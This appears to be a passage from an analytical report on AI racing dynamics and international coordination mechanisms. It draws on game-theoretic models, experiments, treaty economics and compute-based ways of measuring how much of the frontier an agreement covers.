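In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of this competition in which teams could sacrifice safety for speed. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model linked greater danger to competitive pressure and to knowing too much about a rival's progress. It assumed that a catastrophe could be no worse than a safe win was good, so it left out cases in which fear of disaster outweighs the wish to win.

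In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the paper on monitoring a pause, Gan (2026) models three laboratories passing through a "takeoff period". The period begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan separates two reasons for racing. One is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all three, but each laboratory counts only its own loss.

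Suppose one laboratory considers finishing a month later. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth less, and by a further 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It also slows only one of the three sources of danger, which removes a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The laboratory accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough, because no laboratory falls behind a rival and the calculation includes everyone's losses.

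With Gan's main inputs, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. Most of the danger remains because two of the three laboratories are still racing. If the rivals did not slow down at all, the risk would still fall to about 61%.

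A laboratory has little reason to be the first to slow down. If surviving without winning the prize is worth 1, Gan's formulas give each laboratory an expected payoff of about 0.48 when all three race and 1.6 under the common rule. A laboratory that slows down alone gets about 0.38, since it almost certainly loses the prize and still bears most of the risk. One that keeps racing while the other two follow the rule gets about 2.2, so the payoff from staying outside can rise as others join.

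Gan also finds that the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. Shrinking the winner's prize would thus make staying outside less attractive, but it would not remove the externality. In this model, the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits, neither shrinks the prize nor removes the externality, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

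### Falling behind in an experiment

These models assume that players calculate their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. Every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each.

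A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment group.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also expected that a separate test of willingness to gamble would predict who chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

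Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, possibly because each was tempted to be slightly less safe than the rival. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 units each. But a player facing an always-Safe rival could win by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99. If both players gave in to this temptation, they could push each other to choose Unsafe much more often, and two players who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 7 units each.

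The main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, controlling for race position and earlier choices. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead.

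*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same human data with a different statistical method and found that the rival's previous action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight, more than any other factor. The researchers also had AI models play the game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. The models reacted differently to falling behind. Because the results depend largely on the choice of model, simulated developers are a poor substitute for human ones.

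In the experiment, a winner who chose Unsafe endangered only itself, so the results don't show how developers would compete when one developer's risks also threaten others. Participants also could not sign an agreement, so the experiment does not measure willingness to join one. The most useful result for someone designing a mechanism is how participants responded to a rival's last move. If developers behave similarly, one outsider's visible shortcut could make others less willing to join or remain, even when their own chances of winning have not changed.

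### The right to leave

A right to withdraw protects a developer if its outside payoff changes after it joins. Suppose a developer's outside payoff, O₀, has a 70% chance of being 0.05 and a 30% chance of jumping to 0.60, perhaps because an outsider catches up and abandoning restraint becomes valuable. Permanent membership at a coverage of 0.60 is worth 0.192, which is less than the average outside payoff of 0.215, so the developer refuses to sign.

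Now suppose the developer can leave after a notice period that lowers its payoff by 0.10. If O₀ stays low, it remains a member and gets 0.192. If O₀ jumps, it leaves and gets 0.50. On average it gets 0.285, which is 0.070 more than it gets by staying out. The developer would refuse again only if the notice period lowered its payoff by more than about 0.33.

But other members may leave too. In this example, the exit clause is no longer enough to persuade the developer to join if the expected coverage during its membership falls below about 0.48. An exit clause therefore helps most when each party wants insurance against an unlikely event, and least when everyone expects someone to leave soon.

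Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is short by historical standards. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, about 72% had longer notice periods. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years and allowed no withdrawal until it had been in force for about 14 years. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

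Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can still withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause if all the other parties consent, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to leave. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be grounds for withdrawal, and Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify.

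A withdrawal clause does not prevent disputes either. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. A member's outside payoff can therefore change because of actors that were never party to the treaty.

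### The dispute over the inputs

People who disagree about whether staying outside is rational often accept the same logic but assume different inputs. The next table shows the coverage threshold for different values of the added risk of catastrophe and the prize, with w held at 0.40, R at 0.10 and L at 1.5.

| Added catastrophe risk (p) | Prize 0.5 | Prize 1 | Prize 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
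| 10% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

A developer that rates the risk at 2% and the prize at 2 would stay outside whatever the others did, while one that rates the risk at 25% and the prize at 0.5 would join once the mechanism covered a sixth of the frontier. Doubling the prize from 1 to 2 has the same effect as lowering the risk from 25% to 10%. The table probably understates the importance of risk because it keeps the value of membership fixed, when a more dangerous race should also make restraint by others more valuable.

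Opponents of a moratorium tend to emphasise what a country could gain from superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. Roussel and colleagues reply that this advantage is worth little if nobody can control the system that provides it. They argue that leaders increasingly see this danger, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of government AI safety institutes.

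Both sides can also agree that the total risk is high and still disagree about p. A developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% but believe that its rivals would cause one whether or not it joined. Its own p is then close to zero, and staying outside looks rational. Anthropic has objected that if a single company paused, the least cautious developers would catch up. On that view, p is even negative for a developer that restrains itself alone. Such a developer might change its mind given evidence that its rivals would stop if it did, but not given evidence that AI is dangerous.

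Few of the decisive numbers are measurements.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning, relative to cooperation | 1.5 | Judgement by Aarne and Petrie |
| Catastrophe risk in a race | 10% | Aarne and Petrie, guided by a survey of AI researchers |
| Catastrophe risk from a racing winner | 15% | Roussel and colleagues, guided by surveys of experts |
| Catastrophe risk at full speed | 75%, or 25% as a lower case | Gan, from a published scenario and a group of forecasters |
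| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed by Gan |
| Effect of a head start on the odds of winning | 2.5 times per year | Fitted by Gan to an assumed level of research |
| US lead over China | 7 months | Published estimate that Finke uses |

The surveys measure opinions. Aarne and Petrie rely on one from 2023, in which the median respondent among 2,778 machine-learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They double this to 10% because respondents were allowing for the possibility that countries would cooperate and probably left out disasters short of extinction. Neither reason supports 10% over 8% or 20%.

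The value they assign to winning is even less certain. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between leaders who care mostly about keeping what they have, for whom winning would be worth close to 1, and leaders who value each additional resource equally, for whom it could be worth anywhere from 2 to 10. If winning were worth 5 and racing carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, even a side with an equal chance of winning would expect 2.25 from racing and refuse an agreement worth 1.

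Gan sets the strength of a head start's effect so that racing laboratories spend exactly half their computing power on research. The model is therefore not evidence that they would race that hard. If the effect were half as strong, they would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%.

A designer may not need exact values. In the numerical example, with coverage at 0.60 and a prize of 1, the developer joins if it thinks staying outside adds more than about 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With a prize of 2, the threshold rises to about 29 points. Finding out whether a developer's estimate is above or below the threshold is easier than agreeing on a probability.

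## Checking whether each new member makes joining more attractive

When another developer joins a mechanism, membership becomes more valuable to those already inside. Staying outside may become more valuable too, because an outsider can profit from the new member's restraint. A fixed outside payoff, O₀, misses this. The simplest correction lets the payoff change with coverage:

outside payoff = O₀ + ωc

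The Greek letter ω (omega) stands for the change in the outside payoff between zero and full coverage. It is positive if outsiders gain as the mechanism grows and negative if they lose. The joining margin becomes:

joining margin = (V₀ − C − pₕF − O₀) + (ΔV − ω) · c

The margin rises with coverage only if ΔV is greater than ω. If ω is greater, each new member gives the next developer less reason to join, even though membership becomes more valuable. In *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, ω is zero, so each new member gives the next developer more reason to join.

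### Thresholds and ceilings

The margin is zero where:

c* = (C + pₕF + O₀ − V₀) / (ΔV − ω)

The next table resets O₀ to zero to show the effect of ω alone. Every row uses ΔV = 0.80 and the usual burden of 0.2876 from compliance costs and false sanctions.

| Case | Margin at c = 0 | c = 0.30 | c = 0.60 | c = 0.90 | Margin is zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (V₀ = 0, ω = 0) | −0.288 | −0.048 | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.360 |
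| Mild free-riding (V₀ = 0, ω = 0.3) | −0.288 | −0.138 | 0.012 | 0.162 | 0.575 |
| Outsiders lose (V₀ = 0, ω = −0.4) | −0.288 | 0.072 | 0.432 | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Strong free-riding (V₀ = 0.5, ω = 1.2) | 0.212 | 0.092 | −0.028 | −0.148 | 0.531 |

With mild free-riding, the threshold is 0.2876 / 0.50, or 0.575, so the developer still joins at a coverage of 0.60, which is just above it. If outsiders lose as the mechanism grows, the threshold is 0.2876 / 1.20, or 0.240.

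When free-riding is strong, the threshold becomes a ceiling on coverage. Joining is attractive at first because V₀ alone exceeds the burden, but the margin shrinks as coverage grows and reaches zero at a coverage of 0.531. Outsiders want to join below that level and members want to leave above it, so coverage stops growing there. Members and outsiders then both get about 0.637. Everyone would get 1.012 at full coverage, but a small developer would get nearly 1.2 by staying out while all the others joined.

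A designer who watched only the early sign-ups could easily mistake this mechanism for a successful one. A mechanism with a threshold needs a subsidy only until coverage passes the threshold, after which the margin stays positive without it. Under strong free-riding, by contrast, a subsidy worth 0.10 to each member raises the ceiling from 0.531 to 0.781, but coverage falls back if the subsidy ends.

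The ceiling of 0.531 applies to developers too small to change coverage by themselves, but the frontier has only a handful of developers. Suppose it consists of six equal developers and five have joined. The sixth gets 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.00 by staying out and 1.012 by joining and completing the coverage, so it joins. With seven equal developers, the last one would get 1.029 by staying out, so it would not join. This calculation favors the mechanism because it assumes that a developer gains as much from putting its own capacity under the rules as from a rival doing so.

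An additional member makes joining more attractive in one of the AI race models from earlier sections and less attractive in another. In the RAND-style game with two countries, A's joining margin rises from −2 if B stays out to −1 if B joins, but A still does better by staying out. In Gan's race between three laboratories, a laboratory that adopts the slow pace gives up about 0.1 if both rivals are racing and about 0.6 if both have slowed down.

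### A treaty that stops at three members

Economists who study environmental treaties have mostly worked on the free-riding case. Under the test they took from d'Aspremont and colleagues, a treaty is stable if the last country to join did not lose by joining (internal stability) and the next would not gain by joining (external stability).

A report by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works through an example from a 1992 paper by Barrett. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 10 to each of the ten countries, and cutting q units costs that country 0.125q². A country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which one more unit would cost it 10. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so in a treaty with s members, each member cuts 40s units, while each outsider still cuts 40.

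| Members | Cut by each member | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Newest member's gain from joining | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 200 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 0 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | −600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 7,000 | 11,800 | −1,600 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 320 | 13,600 | 26,200 | −7,000 | 161,200 |
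| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | −12,600 | 200,000 |

The third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the FAO assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain from cooperation.

When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by cutting less. If one of four members quits, it reduces its own cut by 120 units and the other three reduce theirs by 40 each. The quitter loses 2,400 in benefits from these reductions but saves 3,000 in costs. The punishment is credible because cutting less is now best for the remaining members. But it is too small to deter the country from leaving, because a member's costs rise with the square of its cut while the damage from one departure grows more slowly.

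With s members, the newest member's gain in this game is −200(s − 1)(s − 3). Changing the benefits or costs changes the 200 but not the 3, and the number of countries doesn't affect the 3 either. If a unit of pollution did twice the harm, cooperation would be worth four times as much, but the treaty would still have three members. Those three capture 45% of the possible gain if five countries share the problem, 12% if ten do, and about 0.1% if a hundred do. Frontier AI is closer to the case of five.

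The number of countries that sign depends on the model's assumptions. In the FAO's comparison, no country signs if each further cut costs the same but brings less benefit than the last. If neither costs nor benefits are proportional to the cuts, anywhere from none to all of the countries may sign, but a large group signs only when cooperating would gain them little. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, also found that only a few countries would cooperate, except in cases such as when one country's emissions have little effect on others. In the published version (1993), they showed that payments between countries could enlarge the group, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

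If the game is repeated and every country threatens to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheats, full cooperation can survive among any number of sufficiently patient countries. But the threat is hard to believe, because after someone had cheated, all the countries would do better to forgive and start again. The FAO report therefore considers only punishments that the countries would not want to renegotiate. In one example, cutting pollution costs 0.99 a unit and up to 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. At a cost of 0.65, up to 102 can, but the gain from cooperating is less than half as large. On this theory, a treaty that nearly every country has signed probably requires little that its members would not have done anyway.

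### How firm the pessimism is

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of work on the problem, including several results that make it look worse. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) found that with quadratic costs and benefits, which economists often assume, a stable treaty can have at most four members, however many countries there are. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) let countries differ and found large stable treaties, but only with members whose participation did little to cut emissions. An AI mechanism could grow in the same way by signing up developers that have no plans to train anything dangerous.

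Outsiders' reactions can further strengthen the incentive to free-ride. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point to leakage, which happens when outsiders pollute more because members pollute less. An AI developer might likewise expand its training runs when members' limits make chips cheaper or engineers easier to hire. In Gan's model, by contrast, two laboratories slow down somewhat when the third does.

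The exceptions mostly come from changing what a country expects the others to do after it leaves. The standard test assumes that they all stay. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the resulting "small stable coalitions" with a rival school's "grand stable coalition". According to Grabisch and colleagues, the rival result depends on the belief that one departure would destroy the whole agreement. In the ten-country game, a country that quits the full treaty gets 32,600 if the other nine stay and 3,800 if they abandon it. Staying is worth 20,000, so a country gains by leaving only if the others stay.

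Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis also considered an intermediate case, in which a country thinking of leaving works out who would leave after it. This gives a much more hopeful result in the ten-country game. A treaty of eight can hold together because the first country to leave would expect two more to follow before the treaty settled at five members. That country would then get 11,800 outside the treaty, compared with 13,600 if it stayed. Eight members achieve 76% of the possible gain. Nobody knows whether governments or AI companies look that far ahead.

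Grabisch and colleagues add a cost of leaving, such as damage to a country's reputation, and find that it can make larger coalitions stable. In the ten-country game, an exit cost of 600 would be just enough to keep a fourth member from leaving. It would not attract a fourth member, because a country still outside would get 6,200 by staying out and only 5,600 by joining. Exit costs therefore help keep an existing coalition together, but they may deter a developer that wants the right to withdraw as insurance.

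Theory alone does not determine the size of a stable coalition. *Stable Coalitions* compares many combinations of rules and payoffs and reports outcomes ranging from a few signatories to full cooperation. The size depends partly on the rules about who may join and on members' guesses about how others will react.

### Whether people accept a partial institution

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested the small-coalition prediction at a laboratory in Amsterdam. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute some or all of them to the group. A contributed point returned 0.4 points to each of the four players in one treatment and 0.65 in another. Each contribution therefore raised the group's total but left the contributor with fewer points than if they had kept it.

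Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed. Members had to contribute all 20 points and shared a running cost of 2. Outsiders could contribute whatever they liked.

In the 0.4 treatment, each member of a three-person organisation earned about 23.3 points, while the outsider could earn 44. Each player earned 20 if nobody contributed and 31.5 if all four joined. A player who cares only about points would accept a three-person organisation but would rather be the outsider. Theory therefore predicted three members in this treatment and, by the same reasoning, two in the other.

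| Result | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Members predicted | 3 | 2 |
| Organisations formed (share of those proposed) | 43% | 61% |
| Share of these that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Chance of approval with three willing players | 23% | 37% |
| Chance of approval with four willing players | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution, with organisations possible | 10.6 | 14.1 |
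| Average contribution in a control group without them | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Players mostly formed organisations that included everyone, and they usually voted down smaller ones that would have paid them more than having none. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness, saying that people would not bind themselves while someone else free-rode. The difference in contributions was statistically significant only in the 0.4 treatment.

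The rejections made free-riding less rewarding than joining for the fourth player. If the other three were willing to join, and a round in which no organisation forms counts as 20 points, then at the approval rates in the 0.4 treatment the fourth player would earn about 28 points on average by joining and about 25.5 by staying out. Staying out would have earned 44 points if the other three had always gone ahead without the fourth player.

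That reluctance was also harmful. More than three-quarters of the proposed three-person organisations in the 0.4 treatment failed. In the 0.65 treatment, players who had failed to form an organisation contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 in the control group, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports a less encouraging experiment, in which few players joined a coalition whose members had to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. Contrary to theory, asking less of members did not attract more players. The encouraging result in Amsterdam may therefore owe a lot to the unanimous vote, which gave every willing player a veto. The Amsterdam players were also identical and could not cheat once they had joined. AI developers differ greatly in size, and a leading laboratory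 may not believe that the others would abandon their plans if it stayed out.

### What members gain from one another

In the opposite case, each new member raises the value of joining more than the value of staying outside. One reason is that members know their rivals are under the same limits, so a developer loses fewer customers when it delays a model for safety tests. Members can also agree on one set of tests in place of several national ones, and warn one another about attacks and accidents. Scholefield and colleagues found that some proposals for AI agreements go beyond safety and would have members share research and its benefits.

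A developer may even want to be regulated if the rules also bind a company it depends on. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which depends on the quality of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

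A simple case of their model shows why both companies might welcome this. Suppose the revenue is twice the product's final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Rule | Added by generalist | Added by specialist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
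| Minimum of 1 for the generalist and 2 for the final product | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum of 0.95 for the final product only | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Without rules, the generalist and the specialist each pay the full cost of their own safety work but get only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. A rule that binds both works as a mutual commitment, and each earns more. If the rule binds only the specialist, the generalist can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the minimum. The product is then less safe than it would be without any rule.

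Laufer and colleagues find the same two effects in more general versions, where the companies bargain over how to split revenue. But their companies are partners in a supply chain, and each benefits directly when the other does better work. Two frontier laboratories competing for the same customers do not share revenue. The result therefore supports a mechanism that covers developers along with the companies that build on their models, but it is weaker evidence about whether rivals would join together.

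### When other people's agreement hurts outsiders

An agreement can harm those who don't join it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller with one object and several possible buyers, each of whom suffers if a particular rival gets it. A buyer that refuses to take part in the sale can still be harmed this way, so what it gets by refusing depends on what the seller and the other buyers then do.

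Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 2 and would each lose 5 if the other acquired it. If the seller lets them bid, each will pay up to 7, because winning gains it 2 and avoids a loss of 5. But the seller can earn more by asking each country for 5 to sell to neither, and threatening to sell to its rival if it refuses. The seller then collects 10 and keeps the weapon.

Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia did not need these weapons but feared who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began to dismantle its arsenal. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and a further $200 million.

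In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber applied a similar idea to international institutions, asking why governments stay in arrangements that leave them worse off. He answers that the winners have "go-it-alone power". They would often continue to benefit without the losers, so the losers can't keep the old situation by refusing to take part. His cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In a review, Cafruny (2001) described the book as a challenge to the leading theories of international relations, which tend to assume that cooperation benefits everyone who signs. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insights into why states join but disagreed with him about why international institutions had grown stronger.

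In the numerical example, this happens when ω is −0.4 and coverage is 0.30. The developer gets −0.048 as a member and −0.120 as an outsider, so it joins, although it would have had zero if nobody had created the mechanism. The same is true at any coverage between 0.240 and 0.360. Having many members is therefore poor evidence that a mechanism benefits them all, and those that joined only because staying out was worse might support any rival arrangement that offered them a way out.

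Harm to outsiders does not always make them join, either. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that some buyers do best to stay out of a market even though staying out does not protect them from its harmful effects. For an AI mechanism, harm to outsiders increases the joining margin only if joining removes that harm. If the members' agreement harms every developer by 0.4 at full coverage, whether or not the developer is a member, ΔV and ω both fall by 0.4 and the margin does not change. Members can also harm outsiders deliberately, for instance by closing their markets to them, but ω in this example covers only the agreement's side effects.

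### Who gets each benefit

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its provider can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. A public good, such as a stable climate, is neither. A club good, such as a satellite network, is excludable but not rivalrous. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will tend to spend too little on AI safety because they bear its costs while everyone shares the benefits.

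For someone deciding whether to join, shared benefits cancel out. Let g be the benefit of full coverage that members and outsiders both get, m the benefit that only members get, f what outsiders gain from members' restraint, and h what outsiders lose from the agreement. Then ΔV = g + m and ω = g + f − h, so:

ΔV − ω = m + h − f

Global safety is the main reason for having a mechanism, but it is part of g and drops out. It affects a developer's decision only to the extent that the developer's own membership makes the world safer, so a large developer has more reason to join than a small one.

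| Effect of wider coverage | Members | Outsiders | Effect on ΔV − ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk of a catastrophe from a member's model | Gain | Gain | None |
| Published safety research | Gain | Gain | None |
| Confidential warnings about accidents and attacks | Gain | – | Raises it |
| Fewer customers lost to less careful rivals | Gain | – | Raises it |
| Common tests that customers come to expect | Gain | Lose | Raises it |
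| Shared computing power or profits | Gain, if shares do not shrink | – | Raises it, if shares do not shrink |
| Customers, staff and chips that members give up | – | Gain | Lowers it |

Shared profits can be a strong reason to join. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, countries would invest in a joint project and receive a return on their shares, while agreeing to ban frontier training elsewhere. But if total profits are fixed, each new investor leaves less for the others, so existing members may not want the mechanism to grow.

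Deciding whether to share safety research with outsiders is harder. Reserving the best methods for members could attract developers, but it would leave outsiders' models more dangerous to everyone. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives countries another reason to keep them private. A designer might publish the methods that prevent catastrophes and reserve other benefits for members, such as security warnings or common approval of products, though the two won't always be easy to separate.

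Changes in membership would be the best evidence of which effects dominate. Suppose a large member leaves for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a change of government. With mild free-riding, a drop in coverage from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers the margin from 0.012 to −0.038, so other members should start to leave. With strong free-riding, a drop from 0.531 to 0.431 raises the margin from zero to 0.04, so an outsider should apply to take the vacant place. The reason for leaving matters because a frightening accident or a new law could make many developers join or leave at once, whatever the sign of ΔV − ω.

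If outsiders win customers, hire engineers and enlarge their training runs faster after a major developer joins than they did before, f is probably large. If customers start asking outsiders why they haven't passed the members' tests, h is probably large. Late joiners demanding more than the founders did also suggests free-riding, though they may just be better at bargaining.

Statements of intent are weaker evidence. A developer that promises to join once its rivals do may mean it, or may expect them never to join. A signed commitment that takes effect automatically when named rivals join is more convincing, because a developer that planned to free-ride would lose the chance by signing.

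## Measuring effective coverage

A developer can tell whether a mechanism has passed the coverage threshold only if it can put a number on coverage. A list of signatories is not enough, because effective coverage counts only verified capacity. An analyst also needs each member's share of frontier capacity, sᵢ, and the fraction of that capacity that inspectors can verify, vᵢ. Effective coverage is the sum over all members:

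c = Σ sᵢvᵢ

Suppose five developers, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of frontier capacity. A stays out and the other four sign. Nominal coverage, which ignores verification, is 0.70. If inspectors can verify half of each member's capacity, effective coverage is 0.35.

With the numerical example's original values and an outside payoff of zero, the threshold is 0.360. Each member's joining margin is 0.80 × 0.35 − 0.2876, or about −0.008. Four of the five developers have signed, but because this margin is negative, each would do better outside.

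Membership is worthwhile only if coverage reaches 0.3595, so verification must reach just over 51% of the members' capacity (0.3595 / 0.70). Raising the verified fraction adds more coverage at a larger member. An increase from 50% to 54% at B adds 0.01, which is just enough to pass the threshold, while E would have to go from 50% to 60% to add as much. If A signed, coverage would stay at 0.35 until A admitted inspectors, but letting them verify even 4% of its capacity would bring coverage above the threshold.

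### What to count

The example takes "capacity" as given, but an analyst has to decide what to measure. The simplest choice is to count developers, which puts nominal coverage at four out of five, or 0.80. The count would be the same if E had stayed out instead of A, even though A has three times E's capacity.

Counting models has a similar flaw. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. But Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. If every Chinese developer joined a mechanism, coverage would rise by about 38 percentage points as a share of the two countries'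 models, but by only about 5 points as a share of the world's AI computing power.

Training compute is a natural denominator because many proposed rules apply above a compute threshold. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. However, many leading developers don't publish their models' training compute. Epoch AI has estimates for several Chinese models that anyone can download, but none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

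Training compute is also a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively for one of the two models, that xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released four months later. Yet the models are only about two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A mechanism that weighted developers by training compute would give Moonshot AI almost no weight.

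An analyst could instead count all AI chips, including those that frontier developers don't use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute suits verification because large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, governments can restrict access to chips, and inspectors can measure what chips do. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending videos and running models that anyone can download.

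Those five laboratories used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five joined and opened every chip to inspection, the mechanism would cover 100% of their compute but only about 38% of the world's.

The threshold has to change with the denominator used to measure coverage. If covering the other chips adds nothing to what a member gains, membership reaches its full value at a coverage of 0.38 instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 0.36 to about 0.14. It is easy to compare coverage on one denominator with a threshold on another, and doing so can reverse the answer.

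The last option is to count only models above a given level of capability. This measure is closest to what people fear, and it excludes chips used to recommend videos. But it covers only existing models, whereas a mechanism for controlling development is mainly meant to govern future ones. The result also depends heavily on where the analyst sets the threshold, because many developers are only a few months behind the leaders.

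For rules about development, the best compromise is probably to measure coverage by the compute that frontier developers use to research, train and run their models, and to use a capability test to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

### Who holds frontier capacity

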